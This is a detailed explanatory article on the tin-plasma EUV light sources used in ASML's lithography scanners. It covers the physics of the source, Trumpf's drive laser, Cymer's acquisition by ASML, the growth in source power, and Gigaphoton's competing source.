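# The EUV light source and its suppliers: Cymer, Trumpf and Gigaphoton

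## How the tin-plasma light source works and who makes it

An EUV light source produces extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). It is part of a chipmaking machine called a scanner, which uses the light to project the pattern of a chip onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive film. The Dutch company ASML builds all the world's EUV scanners. Its San Diego business, which was an independent company called Cymer until 2013, develops the light source, and the German firm Trumpf builds the laser inside it. Chipmakers need these scanners for the finest layers of their most advanced processors and memory chips, so the source matters to the chip industry and to governments that want to keep the technology from China.

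### Why EUV light needs a new kind of source

A scanner exposes the wafer one rectangle at a time, each at most 26 by 33 millimetres. Shorter wavelengths let it print finer lines. The generation before EUV uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nanometres from excimer lasers, a type of gas laser. Chipmakers used that light to print much finer lines than one exposure allows by exposing a single layer two or even four times. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about one-fourteenth as long, but almost every material absorbs it, including air and glass. It therefore has to travel through a vacuum, and the scanner has to use mirrors instead of lenses.

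Ordinary mirrors absorb EUV light too. Scanner mirrors are coated with more than 100 thin layers, alternately molybdenum and silicon, which together reflect a narrow band around 13.5 nanometres. *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography*, a 2017 paper by Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues in San Diego, puts the reflectivity of each mirror below 70 per cent. After ten reflections at 67 per cent, only about 2 per cent of the light is left for the wafer, so the source must produce far more light than the wafer needs.

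EUV sources use hot tin because no lamp gives off useful amounts of this light and no laser emits it directly at the power a factory needs. According to Laser Focus World's *EUV LITHOGRAPHY*, the industry chose 13.5 nanometres over other EUV wavelengths because there was a practical way to produce it at fairly high average power, by focusing an infrared laser on a target to turn it into plasma, a hot ionised gas. Engineers call this laser-produced plasma (LPP). Its main early rival used an electrical discharge to make the plasma. ASML chose LPP over the alternatives because it promised less downtime for maintenance and room to grow to higher power, according to the company's *Our business strategy*.

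### One droplet's path through the source

The source uses tin in the form of droplets because they produce the least debris. Developers tried rotating solid cylinders, thin tapes, sprays and liquid filaments before settling on droplets, and each change reduced the amount of metal that the laser knocked loose without producing light. In the present design, gas pressure drives molten tin through a nozzle as a continuous jet. The jet breaks up into very small drops, about five million a second in one example that Fomenkov and colleagues describe, and these merge in flight, roughly a hundred at a time, into the droplets the laser hits.

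A finished droplet is 20 to 30 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across and flies at 60 to 120 metres a second. It has to arrive within about 2 micrometres of its intended place. The droplets also need enough space between them, because each explosion throws out material and radiation that can deform the next one. At 50,000 droplets a second, a spacing of 1.5 millimetres requires a speed of 75 metres a second. A higher repetition rate, the number of droplets turned into plasma each second, would bring the droplets closer together unless they also flew faster, which requires higher gas pressure behind the nozzle.

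ASML gives the repetition rate of its latest commercial sources as 60,000 a second. Trumpf's web pages and much of the press still quote 50,000, the figure for earlier machines. ASML has run a laboratory source at 100,000.

The laser hits each droplet twice. Its beam is much wider at the focus than the droplet, so most of a single strong pulse would miss. According to Kaliudis in *Flashes of light in a vacuum*, an article for Trumpf, a weak pre-pulse therefore spreads the tin out before the main pulse hits it at full power. *The secret of EUV generation* (Laser Focus World, 2017) gives the diameter of the spread-out tin as about 400 micrometres, more than ten times that of the droplet.

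The expanded tin is less dense as well as wider, so the main pulse heats it throughout its volume instead of at a dense surface, and more of the tin ions emit EUV light. Both changes raise conversion efficiency, the share of the laser's energy that becomes usable 13.5-nanometre light at the plasma. In the San Diego team's development systems, it was about 1 per cent without a pre-pulse and about 2.5 per cent with one. Later work on the shape of the target and of the main pulse raised it above 5 per cent.

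The main pulse heats the tin to about 220,000 degrees Celsius, almost 40 times as hot as the surface of the sun, according to Trumpf's Michael Kösters in Burgbacher's interview *Three questions for the winner of the German Future Prize*. The plasma shines in all directions. The collector, a mirror shaped like part of an ellipsoid, faces the plasma and has a hole in the middle for the laser beam. An ellipsoid has two focal points, and light that leaves one converges on the other. The droplet explodes at the first focal point. The second, called the intermediate focus, is a small opening where the light leaves the source and enters the scanner's optics, and where engineers measure source power.

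Much of the light never reaches the intermediate focus. The collector of an early ASML source covered 5.5 of the 12.6 steradians (the unit of solid angle) in a full sphere, so it missed more than half of the light. The mirror and the gas in the chamber absorb more. Fomenkov and colleagues estimated that a source of the 2017 generation would need more than 20 kilowatts of laser power to deliver 200 watts at the intermediate focus, an efficiency of about 1 per cent. The plasma also has to stay small, because the scanner's optics cannot accept all of the light from a plasma that is too large.

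### Keeping tin off the collector

Every explosion sprays tin towards the collector, a large and very expensive mirror. Without protection, the tin would coat the mirror and fast ions would damage its layers. A steady flow of low-pressure hydrogen through the source chamber, which contains no air, protects the mirror.

The gas slows the tin ions before they reach the mirror and carries heat away from the plasma. It also cleans. Heat and radiation from the plasma split hydrogen molecules into single atoms, which react with tin on the mirror's surface:

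Sn + 4H → SnH₄

The product, stannane, is a gas, and pumps remove it. But stannane decomposes easily, especially on surfaces that already have tin on them, and this deposits the tin again. Fomenkov and colleagues give the net cleaning rate as the rate at which stannane forms, multiplied by one minus the rate of redeposition. The pumps should therefore remove stannane from the chamber quickly, before it hits the walls many times.

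Hydrogen too absorbs some EUV light, and designers accept a loss of 20 to 30 per cent at most. More gas would protect the collector mirror better but dim the source. A more powerful plasma also heats the gas and thins it where it protects the mirror, so protection has to improve each time power goes up.

Some tin collects on the chamber walls, where it can grow into the path of the beam, block the exhaust or drip onto the upward-facing collector. A small obstruction on the straight line between the plasma and the intermediate focus stops particles from flying directly into the scanner, whose mirrors are even harder to replace than the collector. The pre-pulse also slows the ions, because it gives the target a density that falls off gently, which sets up weaker electric fields as the target expands.

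By 2017 collectors had lasted for more than 100 billion pulses. At 50,000 pulses a second, that is about 560 hours (23 days) of continuous firing, although the calendar life is longer because the source pauses between exposures. The industry's early target for the most critical parts was 30,000 hours.

### The drive laser

This laser, called the drive laser, is a carbon dioxide laser that emits infrared light with a wavelength of 10.6 micrometres. It usually stands on the floor below the scanner, and mirrors carry its beam up through the ceiling to the source.

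The choice of wavelength has a physical reason and an industrial one. Laser light can penetrate a plasma only up to a certain density of free electrons, the critical density, where it turns back. Textbook plasma physics gives that density, in electrons per cubic centimetre, as roughly

n = 1.1 × 10²¹ / λ²

with the wavelength λ in micrometres. For a carbon dioxide laser the result is about 10¹⁹. For a common solid-state laser at 1.06 micrometres it is about 10²¹, a hundred times as dense. The carbon dioxide laser therefore puts its energy into thinner plasma, and thinner tin plasma reabsorbs less of its own 13.5-nanometre light on the way out. ASML's planned 1,000-watt source fits this reasoning: it will shape the tin with two pre-pulses at about 1 micrometre but keep the carbon dioxide laser for the main pulse, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech*.

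The industrial reason is that powerful carbon dioxide lasers already existed. Trumpf had long sold them for cutting and welding metal, and its *Generation of EUV radiation using a CO2 high-power laser system and tin* names the company's continuous-beam lasers of more than ten kilowatts as the basis of the new system. The laser needed a new design, however, because the EUV source requires short pulses, each timed to meet a droplet, instead of a continuous beam.

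Trumpf's system makes a weak pulse with exactly the right shape and then amplifies it. Two seed lasers in a seed module produce pulses that average just a few watts. Trumpf states that a preamplifier in the same module raises this to about 100 watts. Four power amplifiers in series then bring the output to what Trumpf now says is 40 kilowatts. The five stages together have a gain of more than 10,000. At 50,000 droplets a second, the output comes to 0.8 joules per droplet, delivered so quickly that peak power reaches several megawatts. The pre-pulse and the main pulse pass through the same amplifiers.

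The first sources that ASML installed at customers' sites, from late 2010, relied on reflected light. They had no seed laser. A mirror or grating stood at one end of the amplifiers, and the tin droplet served as the mirror at the other end. When a droplet crossed the focus, it completed the laser, which fired at the right moment without a timing system. But nobody could control the shape of the pulse, and the design did not scale. Stray reflections inside the laser were a hard problem because they made the excited gas release its stored energy early, which left less for the tin.

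The seeded design solved the first problem but not the second, which was reflected light. Amplifiers strengthen light travelling in either direction, so light that bounces off the tin and back down the chain gains strength at every stage, uses up energy meant for the next pulse, and reaches the seed lasers, the weakest part of the system. Fomenkov and colleagues list better isolation from such effects among the aims of the high-power seed system they developed to get beyond 100 watts of EUV light. Trumpf says the protection built into its seed lasers makes the whole system markedly more stable, and ASML lists preventing feedback between plasma and laser among the advances that made stronger pulses possible.

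According to Kösters, the laser weighs more than 10 tonnes and has almost half a million parts. A redesigned version weighs over 20 tonnes and is meant to deliver more power while consuming less energy. Trumpf (2025) announced its first successful test and planned to start series production in 2026.

### Who makes what

ASML, Trumpf and Zeiss share the work. ASML integrates the system and supplies the droplet generator and the scanner. Its San Diego engineers designed the source and develop it. Trumpf provides the drive laser and components that steer the beam to the tin. The German optics company Zeiss makes the mirrors. In its annual report for 2013, ASML called Zeiss its single supplier of lenses, collectors and other critical optical parts, and listed San Diego among its own manufacturing sites. In World of Photonics' *Hitting a golf ball on the moon*, Peter Kürz of Zeiss likewise says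 that ASML designed the overall system and the plasma source, while its two German partners supplied the laser and the optics.

The pulse that starts Trumpf's German drive laser comes from an American company. Access Laser, of Everett, Washington, makes the low-power carbon dioxide lasers whose beam Trumpf's amplifiers strengthen. Trumpf bought 85 per cent of the company, according to Laser Focus World's *Trumpf acquires majority stake in EUV source maker Access Laser*.

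### How the arrangement came about

Robert Akins and Richard Sandstrom, two laser specialists who had met at the University of California, San Diego, founded Cymer in 1986. The company made excimer lasers for lithography before it worked on EUV, and grew into the leading maker of them. Igor Fomenkov, the lead author of the 2017 paper, had been working on 13.5-nanometre sources since 1997. Cymer had apparently still not settled on a fuel in November 2005, when Hansson, Khodykin and colleagues (2005) presented its plans at a symposium in San Diego and described a collector mirror that would work with either lithium or tin.

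Cymer lacked a powerful enough laser. In *Market Insights*, a 2017 interview with Holton and Thoss, Peter Leibinger, then Trumpf's vice chairman, said Cymer was looking for someone who could build the carbon dioxide laser it needed and "ended up at Trumpf". Leibinger gave the project a 5 per cent chance of commercial success but approved it for what he called cultural reasons. Trumpf's carbon dioxide laser researchers had only ever served the company's own machine-tool division, and he wanted to shake them up. Two or three years later, some 15 to 20 people were working on the project and still did not know whether it was realistic. A long conversation with Akins, by then Cymer's chief executive, persuaded Leibinger to continue.

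Leibinger gave no date for the first approach. Winston's newsletter *Trumpf and the Laser Inside Every EUV Machine* (2026) dates it to 2005. No other source gives the exact year, but 2005 is consistent with Electro Optics' *Trumpf invests 70m euros EUV facility and showcases tech Laser Munich*, which reported around 2015 that Trumpf had been investing in EUV lasers for more than ten years.

In 2007 ASML agreed to buy LPP sources from Cymer over several years, with the first shipment due in 2008, according to *ASML Selects Cymer for EUV Light Source* (2007). Cymer expected to reach 100 watts, the level then thought necessary for economical chip production, by the end of that same year. Five years later its sources at customers' sites were delivering at most 11 watts, enough for a scanner to expose seven wafers an hour. ASML's target was 105 watts and 69 wafers an hour.

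That shortfall led to ASML's takeover of Cymer. On 17 October 2012 ASML (2012) announced that it would buy the company for shares and cash worth €1.95 billion at the time. Cymer's shareholders would receive $20 and 1.1502 ASML shares for each share they held, a premium of 61 per cent over the average price of the previous 30 days. The two companies had worked together closely for more than a year, and ASML argued that a merger would reduce risk, speed up development and simplify the supply chain. It also acknowledged that the light source was limiting the productivity of its EUV scanners. Akins gave a financial reason for the deal, which was that Cymer had been investing heavily in EUV and ASML had more to invest.

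The competition question concerned Cymer's existing business more than EUV. *ASML-Cymer merger imminent after Korean approval* (2013) reports the Korea Fair Trade Commission's finding that in 2011 Cymer held 72 per cent of the market for DUV light sources and its Japanese rival Gigaphoton 28 per cent, while ASML had more than 80 per cent of the market for lithography systems and Nikon 16 per cent. It adds that the great majority of Cymer's lasers already went into ASML machines. But rival scanner makers also depended on Cymer. After the merger, ASML could in principle hurt them by withholding lasers or raising prices, and hurt Gigaphoton by building scanners that accepted only Cymer's lasers.

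ASML offered commitments on both points from the start. It would run Cymer's commercial operations as an independent division, sell DUV and EUV sources to all customers at arm's length, and keep its scanners compatible with every manufacturer's light sources. Regulators in the United States, Germany, Taiwan and Israel cleared the deal, as did the American committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks. The Japan Fair Trade Commission took longer. It announced a second-stage review in February and asked third parties for comments (*The JFTC Opens Secondary Review Concerning a Proposed Acquisition of Shares*, 2013), then cleared the deal at the start of May, according to ASML (2013).

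Korea, home of the major ASML customer Samsung, was the last to rule on the deal and made the promises conditions of its approval. The sales units of ASML and Cymer had to operate separately, with a firewall to stop them sharing confidential information, according to MLex's *KFTC issues remedies in ASML's acquisition of Cymer* (2013). The merged company also had to buy and sell light sources on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Because this condition covered buying as well as selling, it protected Gigaphoton as well as rival scanner makers. ASML completed the purchase on 30 May 2013.

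ASML's promise to supply everyone extended to EUV sources, but no other company has brought an EUV scanner to market, so ASML has had no rival scanner maker to sell them to.

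## Source power: what it measures and how it rose

Source power is the usable EUV power, in watts, that passes through the intermediate focus. Only light in a band 2 per cent wide around 13.5 nanometres is usable, because the scanner's mirrors reflect little else. The power must also be steady, because printing a chip's finest features requires accuracy to within a few per cent in the dose, the energy that each square centimetre of wafer receives. Fomenkov and colleagues therefore included a result in their record of Cymer's progress only if the source had kept the dose within specification for at least an hour.

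The power that reaches the wafer is several hundred times smaller than the power at the intermediate focus. According to a 2017 estimate, exposing 100 wafers an hour took about 0.55 watts at the wafer and more than 200 watts at the intermediate focus.

### The arithmetic

Source power is the product of three factors:

source power = laser power on the tin × conversion efficiency × share of the EUV light collected and transmitted

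*Advances in EUV light sources* (Farrar, La Fontaine and colleagues, 2012) gives Cymer's targets for source power, laser power and conversion efficiency. For a 250-watt source, Cymer planned on 29 kilowatts of laser power and a conversion efficiency of 3.5 per cent. That makes 1,015 watts of EUV light at the plasma, so Cymer expected about a quarter of it to arrive. The same share gives a plausible result for current machines. With Trumpf's 40 kilowatts of laser power and the 6 per cent conversion efficiency that Cymer had reached on test sources by 2017, about 600 watts would arrive, which is the usual figure for ASML's strongest production source.

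Source power also equals the EUV energy of one pulse multiplied by the repetition rate. A source that delivers 600 watts at 60,000 pulses a second and one that delivers 1,000 watts at 100,000 pulses a second both put out 10 millijoules per pulse. On these figures, all of ASML's latest gain comes from the higher rate. Earlier growth came almost entirely from stronger pulses. A 20-watt source of 2012, firing about 50,000 times a second, delivered 0.4 millijoules per pulse. Between that source and the 600-watt one, pulse energy rose 25-fold and the repetition rate rose by about a fifth.

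### Burst power, sustained power and shipped power

In 2012 Cymer could correctly report a source power of 160, 50 or 20 watts. The 160 watts was the power within short bursts from an experimental source with a duty cycle (the share of time it fires) of about 3 per cent, so its average power over time was about 5 watts.

*Laser pre-pulse proves key to EUV ramp* (Hatcher, 2012) reports that the 50 watts was an average that another laboratory source sustained at a duty cycle of 80 per cent. The source ran without active dose control, and engineers synchronised the laser and the droplets by hand. It reached 90 watts within a burst at a low duty cycle but only 60 at a high one, because the pulses and droplets were harder to keep synchronised when it fired for longer.

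The version installed at chipmakers could produce 20 watts with its dose control running, but customers' sources delivered at most 11 watts that year.

A laboratory result can take years to reach a factory, even if it meets all the factory's requirements. In late 2015 or early 2016, Cymer ran a source at 210 watts for an hour, at full duty cycle and with the dose under control. ASML says sources reached 250 watts in volume production in 2018.

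### From 1 watt to 250 watts

The source in ASML's first prototype EUV scanner, released in 2010, delivered one watt. By 2011, sources at several customer sites produced up to 10 watts. Their lasers put about 8 kilowatts on the tin, but the tin converted only 0.8 per cent of that to EUV light, and the controls held nearly half of the resulting power in reserve to keep the dose even.

Seed lasers raised the output of development systems to 30 watts. The pre-pulse then more than doubled conversion efficiency. By 2013, the development systems reached 50 watts under dose control, with 12 kilowatts of laser power on the tin and a reserve of about 30 per cent.

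The laser and its optics limited further increases in power. The lenses that focused the beam performed poorly as they heated up, and three amplifiers could not supply enough power. For the next scanner model, engineers replaced the lenses with mirrors and added a fourth amplifier. The first of these sources produced just over 40 watts in mid-2014, and later improvements raised their output to 80 and then 100 watts.

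To exceed 100 watts, the San Diego team combined stronger amplifiers with its seed system, which now had better isolation and more preamplification. Peak power in each pulse rose two- to threefold. This increase, along with better-shaped tin targets, raised conversion efficiency again and made the 210-watt run possible. In 2018, ASML's source produced 250 watts, enough for 125 wafers an hour, and chipmakers began volume production at that point.

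Cymer and ASML had expected all of this much sooner:

| Forecast made | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 100 watts by the end of 2008 | Reached at customer sites after mid-2014 |
| May 2012 | 100 watts and 60 wafers an hour by the end of 2012 | 40 watts and 30 wafers an hour in early 2013 |
| May 2012 | 125 wafers an hour by mid-2015 | 2018 |
| Early 2013 | 105 watts and 70 wafers an hour by mid-2014 | Just over 40 watts in mid-2014 |

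In May 2012 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief financial officer, told investors that "wattage is not the issue". He thought the problem was reliability, because a scanner had to work 75 per cent of the time. Cymer's sources were available only about 70 per cent of the time, and a droplet generator held only enough tin for a week. But power was also a problem. Eight months later ASML's chief executive, Eric Meurice, admitted that the company had missed its 2012 performance targets, according to optics.org's *Cymer pushes high-yielding EUV source to 55W* (2013).

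### From 250 watts to 1,000 watts

ASML had a prototype source running at 500 watts by 2022. The technology reached customers in the NXE:3800E scanner, which ASML first delivered in 2024. *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput in next-generation EUV lithography* (Hummler, 2024) attributes the increase to a better droplet generator, a stronger drive laser, an improved collector and tighter control of the plasma. Slides by ASML (2023) also cite a higher droplet frequency and a new tin management system.

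Published figures for this generation differ, mostly because they come from different dates. Hummler's "above 500 watts" is from February 2024. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026), published in February 2026, gives 600 watts for ASML's strongest industrial source and places it on High-NA scanners, a newer type whose wider-angle optics print finer features. TechSpot gives the same 600 watts for recent production machines in general. These accounts are consistent because, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*, the NXE:3800E and the High-NA models share the higher-power source.

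The wafer counts vary for a similar reason. Tom's Hardware's *ASML delivers 3rd generation EUV chipmaking tool for 2nm and beyond* reported at the time that the first NXE:3800E machines processed 195 wafers an hour and needed an upgrade to reach 220. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 gives the specification as 220, while chief executive Christophe Fouquet cites 230. The High-NA EXE:5200B processes 175 wafers an hour.

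ASML first produced 1,000 watts in a laboratory demonstration in San Diego in April 2025, and gave details to the press in February 2026. Michael Purvis, who leads the company's work on source technology, said the system produces 1,000 watts under the same requirements it would face at a customer's site, and not just for a very short time, according to CGTN's *ASML unveils EUV light source advance that could yield 50% more chips* (2026).

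ASML calls the higher repetition rate its biggest step towards 1,000 watts. Cymer had already tried raising the rate in 2012, but conversion efficiency held at about 3 per cent only up to 60,000 droplets a second, began to fall at 70,000 and dropped sharply at 80,000. Photographs taken at 120,000 droplets a second show that efficiency fell because each explosion deformed the next droplet, half a millimetre behind. To be 1.5 millimetres apart at 100,000 a second, droplets must travel at 150 metres a second, well above the typical speed in 2017.

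Another change was the second pre-pulse. Van Gerven also lists stronger laser pulses, although according to the published figures each droplet yields no more EUV light than before. The laser's average power has to rise in any case. If the same share of laser light became source power as now, 1,000 watts would require about 67 kilowatts of laser light. ASML says the higher rate also made the system more power-efficient, so the requirement may be lower.

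ASML expects customers to have the new source by 2030. A spokesperson told van Gerven that no obstacles to industrialising it remained, but the company told the German news site heise online that the tests were a research milestone, not a commercial one. Given the record of missed forecasts, 2030 is a target rather than a firm date, but it leaves more time than earlier steps took. The 500-watt prototype of 2022 took about three years to become a machine at full specification, and the 1,000-watt source has almost five.

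### What more power buys

The scanner needs a fixed amount of light energy to expose each wafer, so a stronger source finishes the exposure sooner. This spreads the machine's purchase price and the cleanroom space it occupies over more wafers, which matters because the machines are so expensive. In 2012, ASML was already quoting €65 million before extras.

ASML projects that a 1,000-watt source will raise output from 220 to 330 wafers an hour. Power would grow by 67 per cent but output by only 50 per cent, because more light does not shorten the time the scanner takes to load each wafer, align it and move it from one exposure field to the next.

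This overhead can be estimated from ASML's page on an older model, *TWINSCAN NXE:3400C*. That machine processes 170 wafers an hour at a dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre and 135 at a dose of 30, or one wafer every 21.2 and 26.7 seconds. The extra 10 millijoules add 5.5 seconds, so the first 20 take about 11 seconds, leaving roughly 10 seconds of overhead. Because throughput falls as the dose rises, wafer counts are comparable only at the same dose. At 30 millijoules, throughput has risen from 135 wafers an hour on this machine to 220 on the NXE:3800E.

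The same method suggests that more light alone will not produce 330 wafers an hour. At that rate, each wafer takes 10.9 seconds, against 16.4 seconds now. Faster exposure alone could achieve this only if the present overhead were less than 3 seconds. With an overhead of 8 seconds, a 1,000-watt source would bring the machine to only about 275 wafers an hour. The projection is therefore probably based on faster mechanics too, and ASML told heise online that the scanner will have to move its masks, the plates that carry the chip pattern, more quickly. Part of the NXE:3800E's gain likewise came from faster wafer stages and a new wafer handler.

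### Electricity, heat and tin

Very little of the electricity that an EUV scanner uses becomes useful light. ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation* gives the energy use of the NXE:3800E in 2025 as 5.5 kilowatt-hours per wafer pass, down from 5.9 the year before but above the company's target of 5.1. At 220 wafers an hour, that is about 1.2 megawatts for the whole machine. A source power of 600 watts is 1.5 per cent of the 40 kilowatts of laser light and 0.05 per cent of the electrical power. Nguyen, of the American start-up xLight, calls plasma sources inefficient in *Free-Electron Lasers for Large-Scale EUV Lithography* (2026). Although xLight is developing a rival source, these figures support the criticism.

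Energy use per wafer has fallen by 57 per cent since 2018, and ASML wants to cut it by another 30 to 40 per cent over the next five to ten years. If it achieves that at 330 wafers an hour, the machine will draw 1.1 to 1.3 megawatts, about as much as now. The source would have to deliver two-thirds more EUV light using roughly the same amount of electricity.

Wear on the collector mirror could offset some of the gain. In 2017 collectors lost about 0.4 per cent of their reflectivity for every billion pulses. A collector that survives 100 billion pulses lasts 23 days of continuous firing at 50,000 pulses a second, but less than 12 days at 100,000. Unless each pulse does less damage than in 2017, chipmakers will have to stop the machine more often to replace the mirror.

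Tin consumption also rises with the repetition rate. A droplet 30 micrometres across weighs about a tenth of a microgram, so a day of continuous firing at 100,000 droplets a second would use roughly 850 grams of tin, compared with about 500 grams at 60,000. The source has to catch or pump away all of it. The extra heat will thin the protective hydrogen further.

Purvis sees "a reasonably clear path" to 1,500 watts and no fundamental reason why ASML could not reach 2,000. At 10 millijoules per pulse, those levels would take 150,000 and 200,000 droplets a second. Van Gerven puts the eventual throughput at 400 to 500 wafers an hour. ASML is staying with tin plasma for now. *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* (Shilov, September 2026) reported that the company was concentrating on its 1,000-watt systems instead of a source based on a particle accelerator.

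### Solid-state drive lasers

Another way to save electricity is to replace the carbon dioxide laser with a solid-state laser, which generates light in a crystal or glass instead of a gas. Researchers expect such lasers to turn a much larger share of their electricity into light, according to *Characterization of 1- and 2-μm-wavelength laser-produced microdroplet-tin plasma for generating extreme-ultraviolet light* (2020). They are also more compact.

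The drawback of solid-state lasers is that they convert less of their energy into EUV light. In Cymer's early tests on solid tin, a solid-state laser at 1.06 micrometres converted 2 to 2.5 per cent, and a carbon dioxide laser 4 to 5 per cent. But plasma absorbs short-wavelength laser light better, so the best wavelength may lie between those of the two lasers. In simulations reported in *Characterization of plasmas driven by laser wavelengths in the 1.064-10.6 μm range* (2022), conversion efficiency for tin droplets peaked near 4 micrometres.

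Experiments have concentrated on lasers with a wavelength of 2 micrometres. *Characterization of angularly resolved EUV emission from 2-μm-wavelength laser-driven Sn plasmas* (2021) describes an experiment in which a 1-micrometre pre-pulse flattened the tin before a 2-micrometre main pulse hit it. The paper estimates that a conversion efficiency of 3 per cent might be enough to match the overall efficiency of carbon dioxide laser systems, measured from electrical input to EUV light.

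Even if the two lasers used the same amount of electricity, the one with lower conversion efficiency would have to deliver more light to the source. At 3 per cent conversion instead of 6, a 600-watt source needs 80 kilowatts of laser light instead of 40, and the chamber has to handle the extra heat. Higher conversion would reduce both the laser power needed and the heat. According to *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (2026), near-infrared lasers have so far reached less than 30 per cent of the conversion efficiency that theory predicts for them.

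## Single-source supply: could anyone else make the source or its laser?

A single-source supplier is the only firm from which a buyer gets a part, whether or not another firm could make it. Some buyers choose to have one supplier because paying two would cost too much, and they could switch, given time, if that supplier failed. Others have no choice because only one firm knows how to make the part. According to ASML's annual report for 2025, EUV parts are so complex and specialised that buying them from several firms is often uneconomic, and in many cases the company follows a principle of "single sourcing, dual competence". This suggests that one firm makes the part while a second keeps the ability to make it.

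ASML makes the light source itself and supplies it with each scanner. It buys the drive laser from Trumpf and has no second supplier for it. Two Japanese companies have made progress toward a substitute. Gigaphoton built a complete tin-plasma source, and Mitsubishi Electric built laser amplifiers for it.

### Gigaphoton's design

ASML once used EUV sources from two companies. It shipped six scanners of its early NXE:3100 model, five with Cymer's source and one with an electrical-discharge source from XTREME, according to *半導体量産露光用高出力EUV光源の開発状況* (2017), a progress report by Gigaphoton managers Mizoguchi, Saitou and Yamazaki. XTREME closed in May 2013, the month ASML completed its purchase of Cymer. The managers wrote that source makers were in a "Death Valley", with development costs rising while the EUV business kept slipping.

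Gigaphoton survived because it had another business, excimer lasers, and a rich parent, the machinery maker Komatsu. Komatsu and the lamp maker Ushio founded it in 2000 as an equal joint venture to make those lasers. By 2011 Gigaphoton urgently needed to develop an EUV source and was working on laser-produced plasma, while Ushio was pursuing the discharge method. Komatsu bought Ushio's half that year.

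Gigaphoton's EUV source, like Cymer's, used tin droplets, a pre-pulse and a carbon dioxide laser. But its pre-pulse came from a separate solid-state laser and lasted only 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). *Performance of 100-W HVM LPP-EUV source* (Mizoguchi, Nakarai and colleagues, 2015) explains why the length matters. A 10-nanosecond pulse, a thousand times longer, boils tin off one side of the droplet, and the recoil flattens the rest and pushes it away. A 10-picosecond pulse ends before the tin can boil off. It sends a shock wave through the droplet and shatters it into a fine mist, which expands in all directions without moving away. In a small test device, the shorter pulse raised conversion efficiency from 3.3 to 4.7 per cent.

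Gigaphoton also used magnets to protect the collector. Two superconducting coils, one on each side of the chamber, produced a strong magnetic field. Tin ions spiral around magnetic field lines, so most of them travelled along the field to catchers at the sides instead of hitting the collector. The field does not deflect neutral atoms, so the mist helped here too, because with the picosecond pre-pulse more than 99 per cent of the tin became ionised. A gas removed tin that still reached the collector.

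This protection needed to be nearly perfect, because a film of tin one nanometre thick reduces the mirror's reflectivity by 10 per cent. In an early prototype, tin covered parts of the collector after three days. Simulations showed that the tin was drifting back out of the catchers, and Gigaphoton redesigned them.

### What the source achieved

In October 2013 Gigaphoton and Mitsubishi Electric announced a drive laser of more than 20 kilowatts, enough in principle for 250 watts of EUV light. Gigaphoton's prototype source averaged 15 watts at the time, and Cymer had reported stable operation at 55 watts, according to *Japanese partners develop new laser for EUV lithography* (2013).

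Progress was fast over the next year, but the headline figures were for power within bursts:

| Date | Power in bursts | Duty cycle | Length of run | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | 118 watts | 70% | 10 minutes | about 83 watts |
| Early 2015 | 140 watts | 50% | 10 minutes | 70 watts |
| November 2015 | 113 watts | 75% | 143 hours | about 85 watts |
| 2016–17 | 113 watts | 95% | 134 hours | about 107 watts |

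The trade magazine Laser Focus World reported the 140-watt result as continuous operation in *Gigaphoton achieves continuous 140W EUV light source output at 50-percent duty cycle* (2015). But in a longer test from the same period, burst power fell from 125 to 95 watts within two hours. The 113-watt runs were therefore an advance despite their lower power. The source ran for almost six days, and in the last run it fired nearly all the time, with its energy steady to within half a per cent. Over roughly a week at this power level, the collector lost about 0.4 per cent of its reflectivity per billion pulses, the same rate as ASML's collectors at the time.

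Gigaphoton planned to reach 250 watts by the end of 2015, but its first pilot machine, whose figures are in the last row of the table, started only in September 2016. The company later exceeded 250 watts in bursts over more than 10 billion pulses. Ten billion pulses take about 28 hours at the design rate of 100,000 a second. Gigaphoton then aimed for 330 watts, with a 26-kilowatt laser and a conversion efficiency of 6 per cent. Its engineers were still publishing on a source of more than 300 watts in October 2021.

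### Why it won no scanner business

Gigaphoton was behind Cymer whenever ASML might have wanted an alternative supplier. When Gigaphoton's pilot machine was averaging 107 watts, Cymer had already sustained 210 watts. By 2018, ASML's sources were producing 250 watts in chip factories. Gigaphoton never had a source in a chip factory, where it would have had to meet targets for availability and maintenance as well as power.

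ASML's ownership of Cymer made a sale even less likely. ASML had spent almost €2 billion to fix the source and would have needed a strong reason to buy another from a competitor. But ownership alone did not keep Gigaphoton out of ASML's scanners. Gigaphoton also competed with Cymer in deep-ultraviolet lasers, and its share of that world market grew after the merger. In 2011, Gigaphoton claimed about half the market, while Korea's competition authority put its share at only 28 per cent. By its own count, Gigaphoton reached 52 per cent in fiscal 2014 and 63 per cent in fiscal 2015.

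Chipmakers could ask for Gigaphoton's deep-ultraviolet lasers because these were already running in chip factories, with availability above 99.6 per cent. Gigaphoton had no similarly proven EUV source. An EUV source is also much harder to exchange, because its vacuum chamber attaches directly to the scanner and its light has to enter the optics at the right angle. Gigaphoton had tilted its second prototype by 62 degrees to match ASML's scanners, so it clearly hoped to sell to ASML or its customers.

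Gigaphoton had nobody to sell to except ASML. Nikon shipped an experimental EUV scanner in 2008 but never brought one to market. A second scanner maker might have backed Gigaphoton to avoid depending on a competitor for its source, and might have accepted lower power at first. Gigaphoton's technical lag is enough to explain why it had no orders before 2018. After that, the lack of an independent buyer matters more, because a source of 250 or 330 watts could have been good enough for a rival scanner but gave ASML no reason to switch.

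### From scanners to inspection machines

Gigaphoton now applies the technology to machines that inspect masks for defects. These machines inspect a small area at a time, so they need a bright spot of light more than a large total amount of light. Ueda, Iwamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Development progress of Gigaphoton's LPP EUV light source for inspection systems*, reported 1,500 hours (about two months) of continuous operation, with 99 per cent availability and no loss of reflectivity on the collector mirror. The energy was steady to within 5 per cent, ten times looser than in the 2016–17 run. This source uses a flow of hydrogen to keep tin off the mirror.

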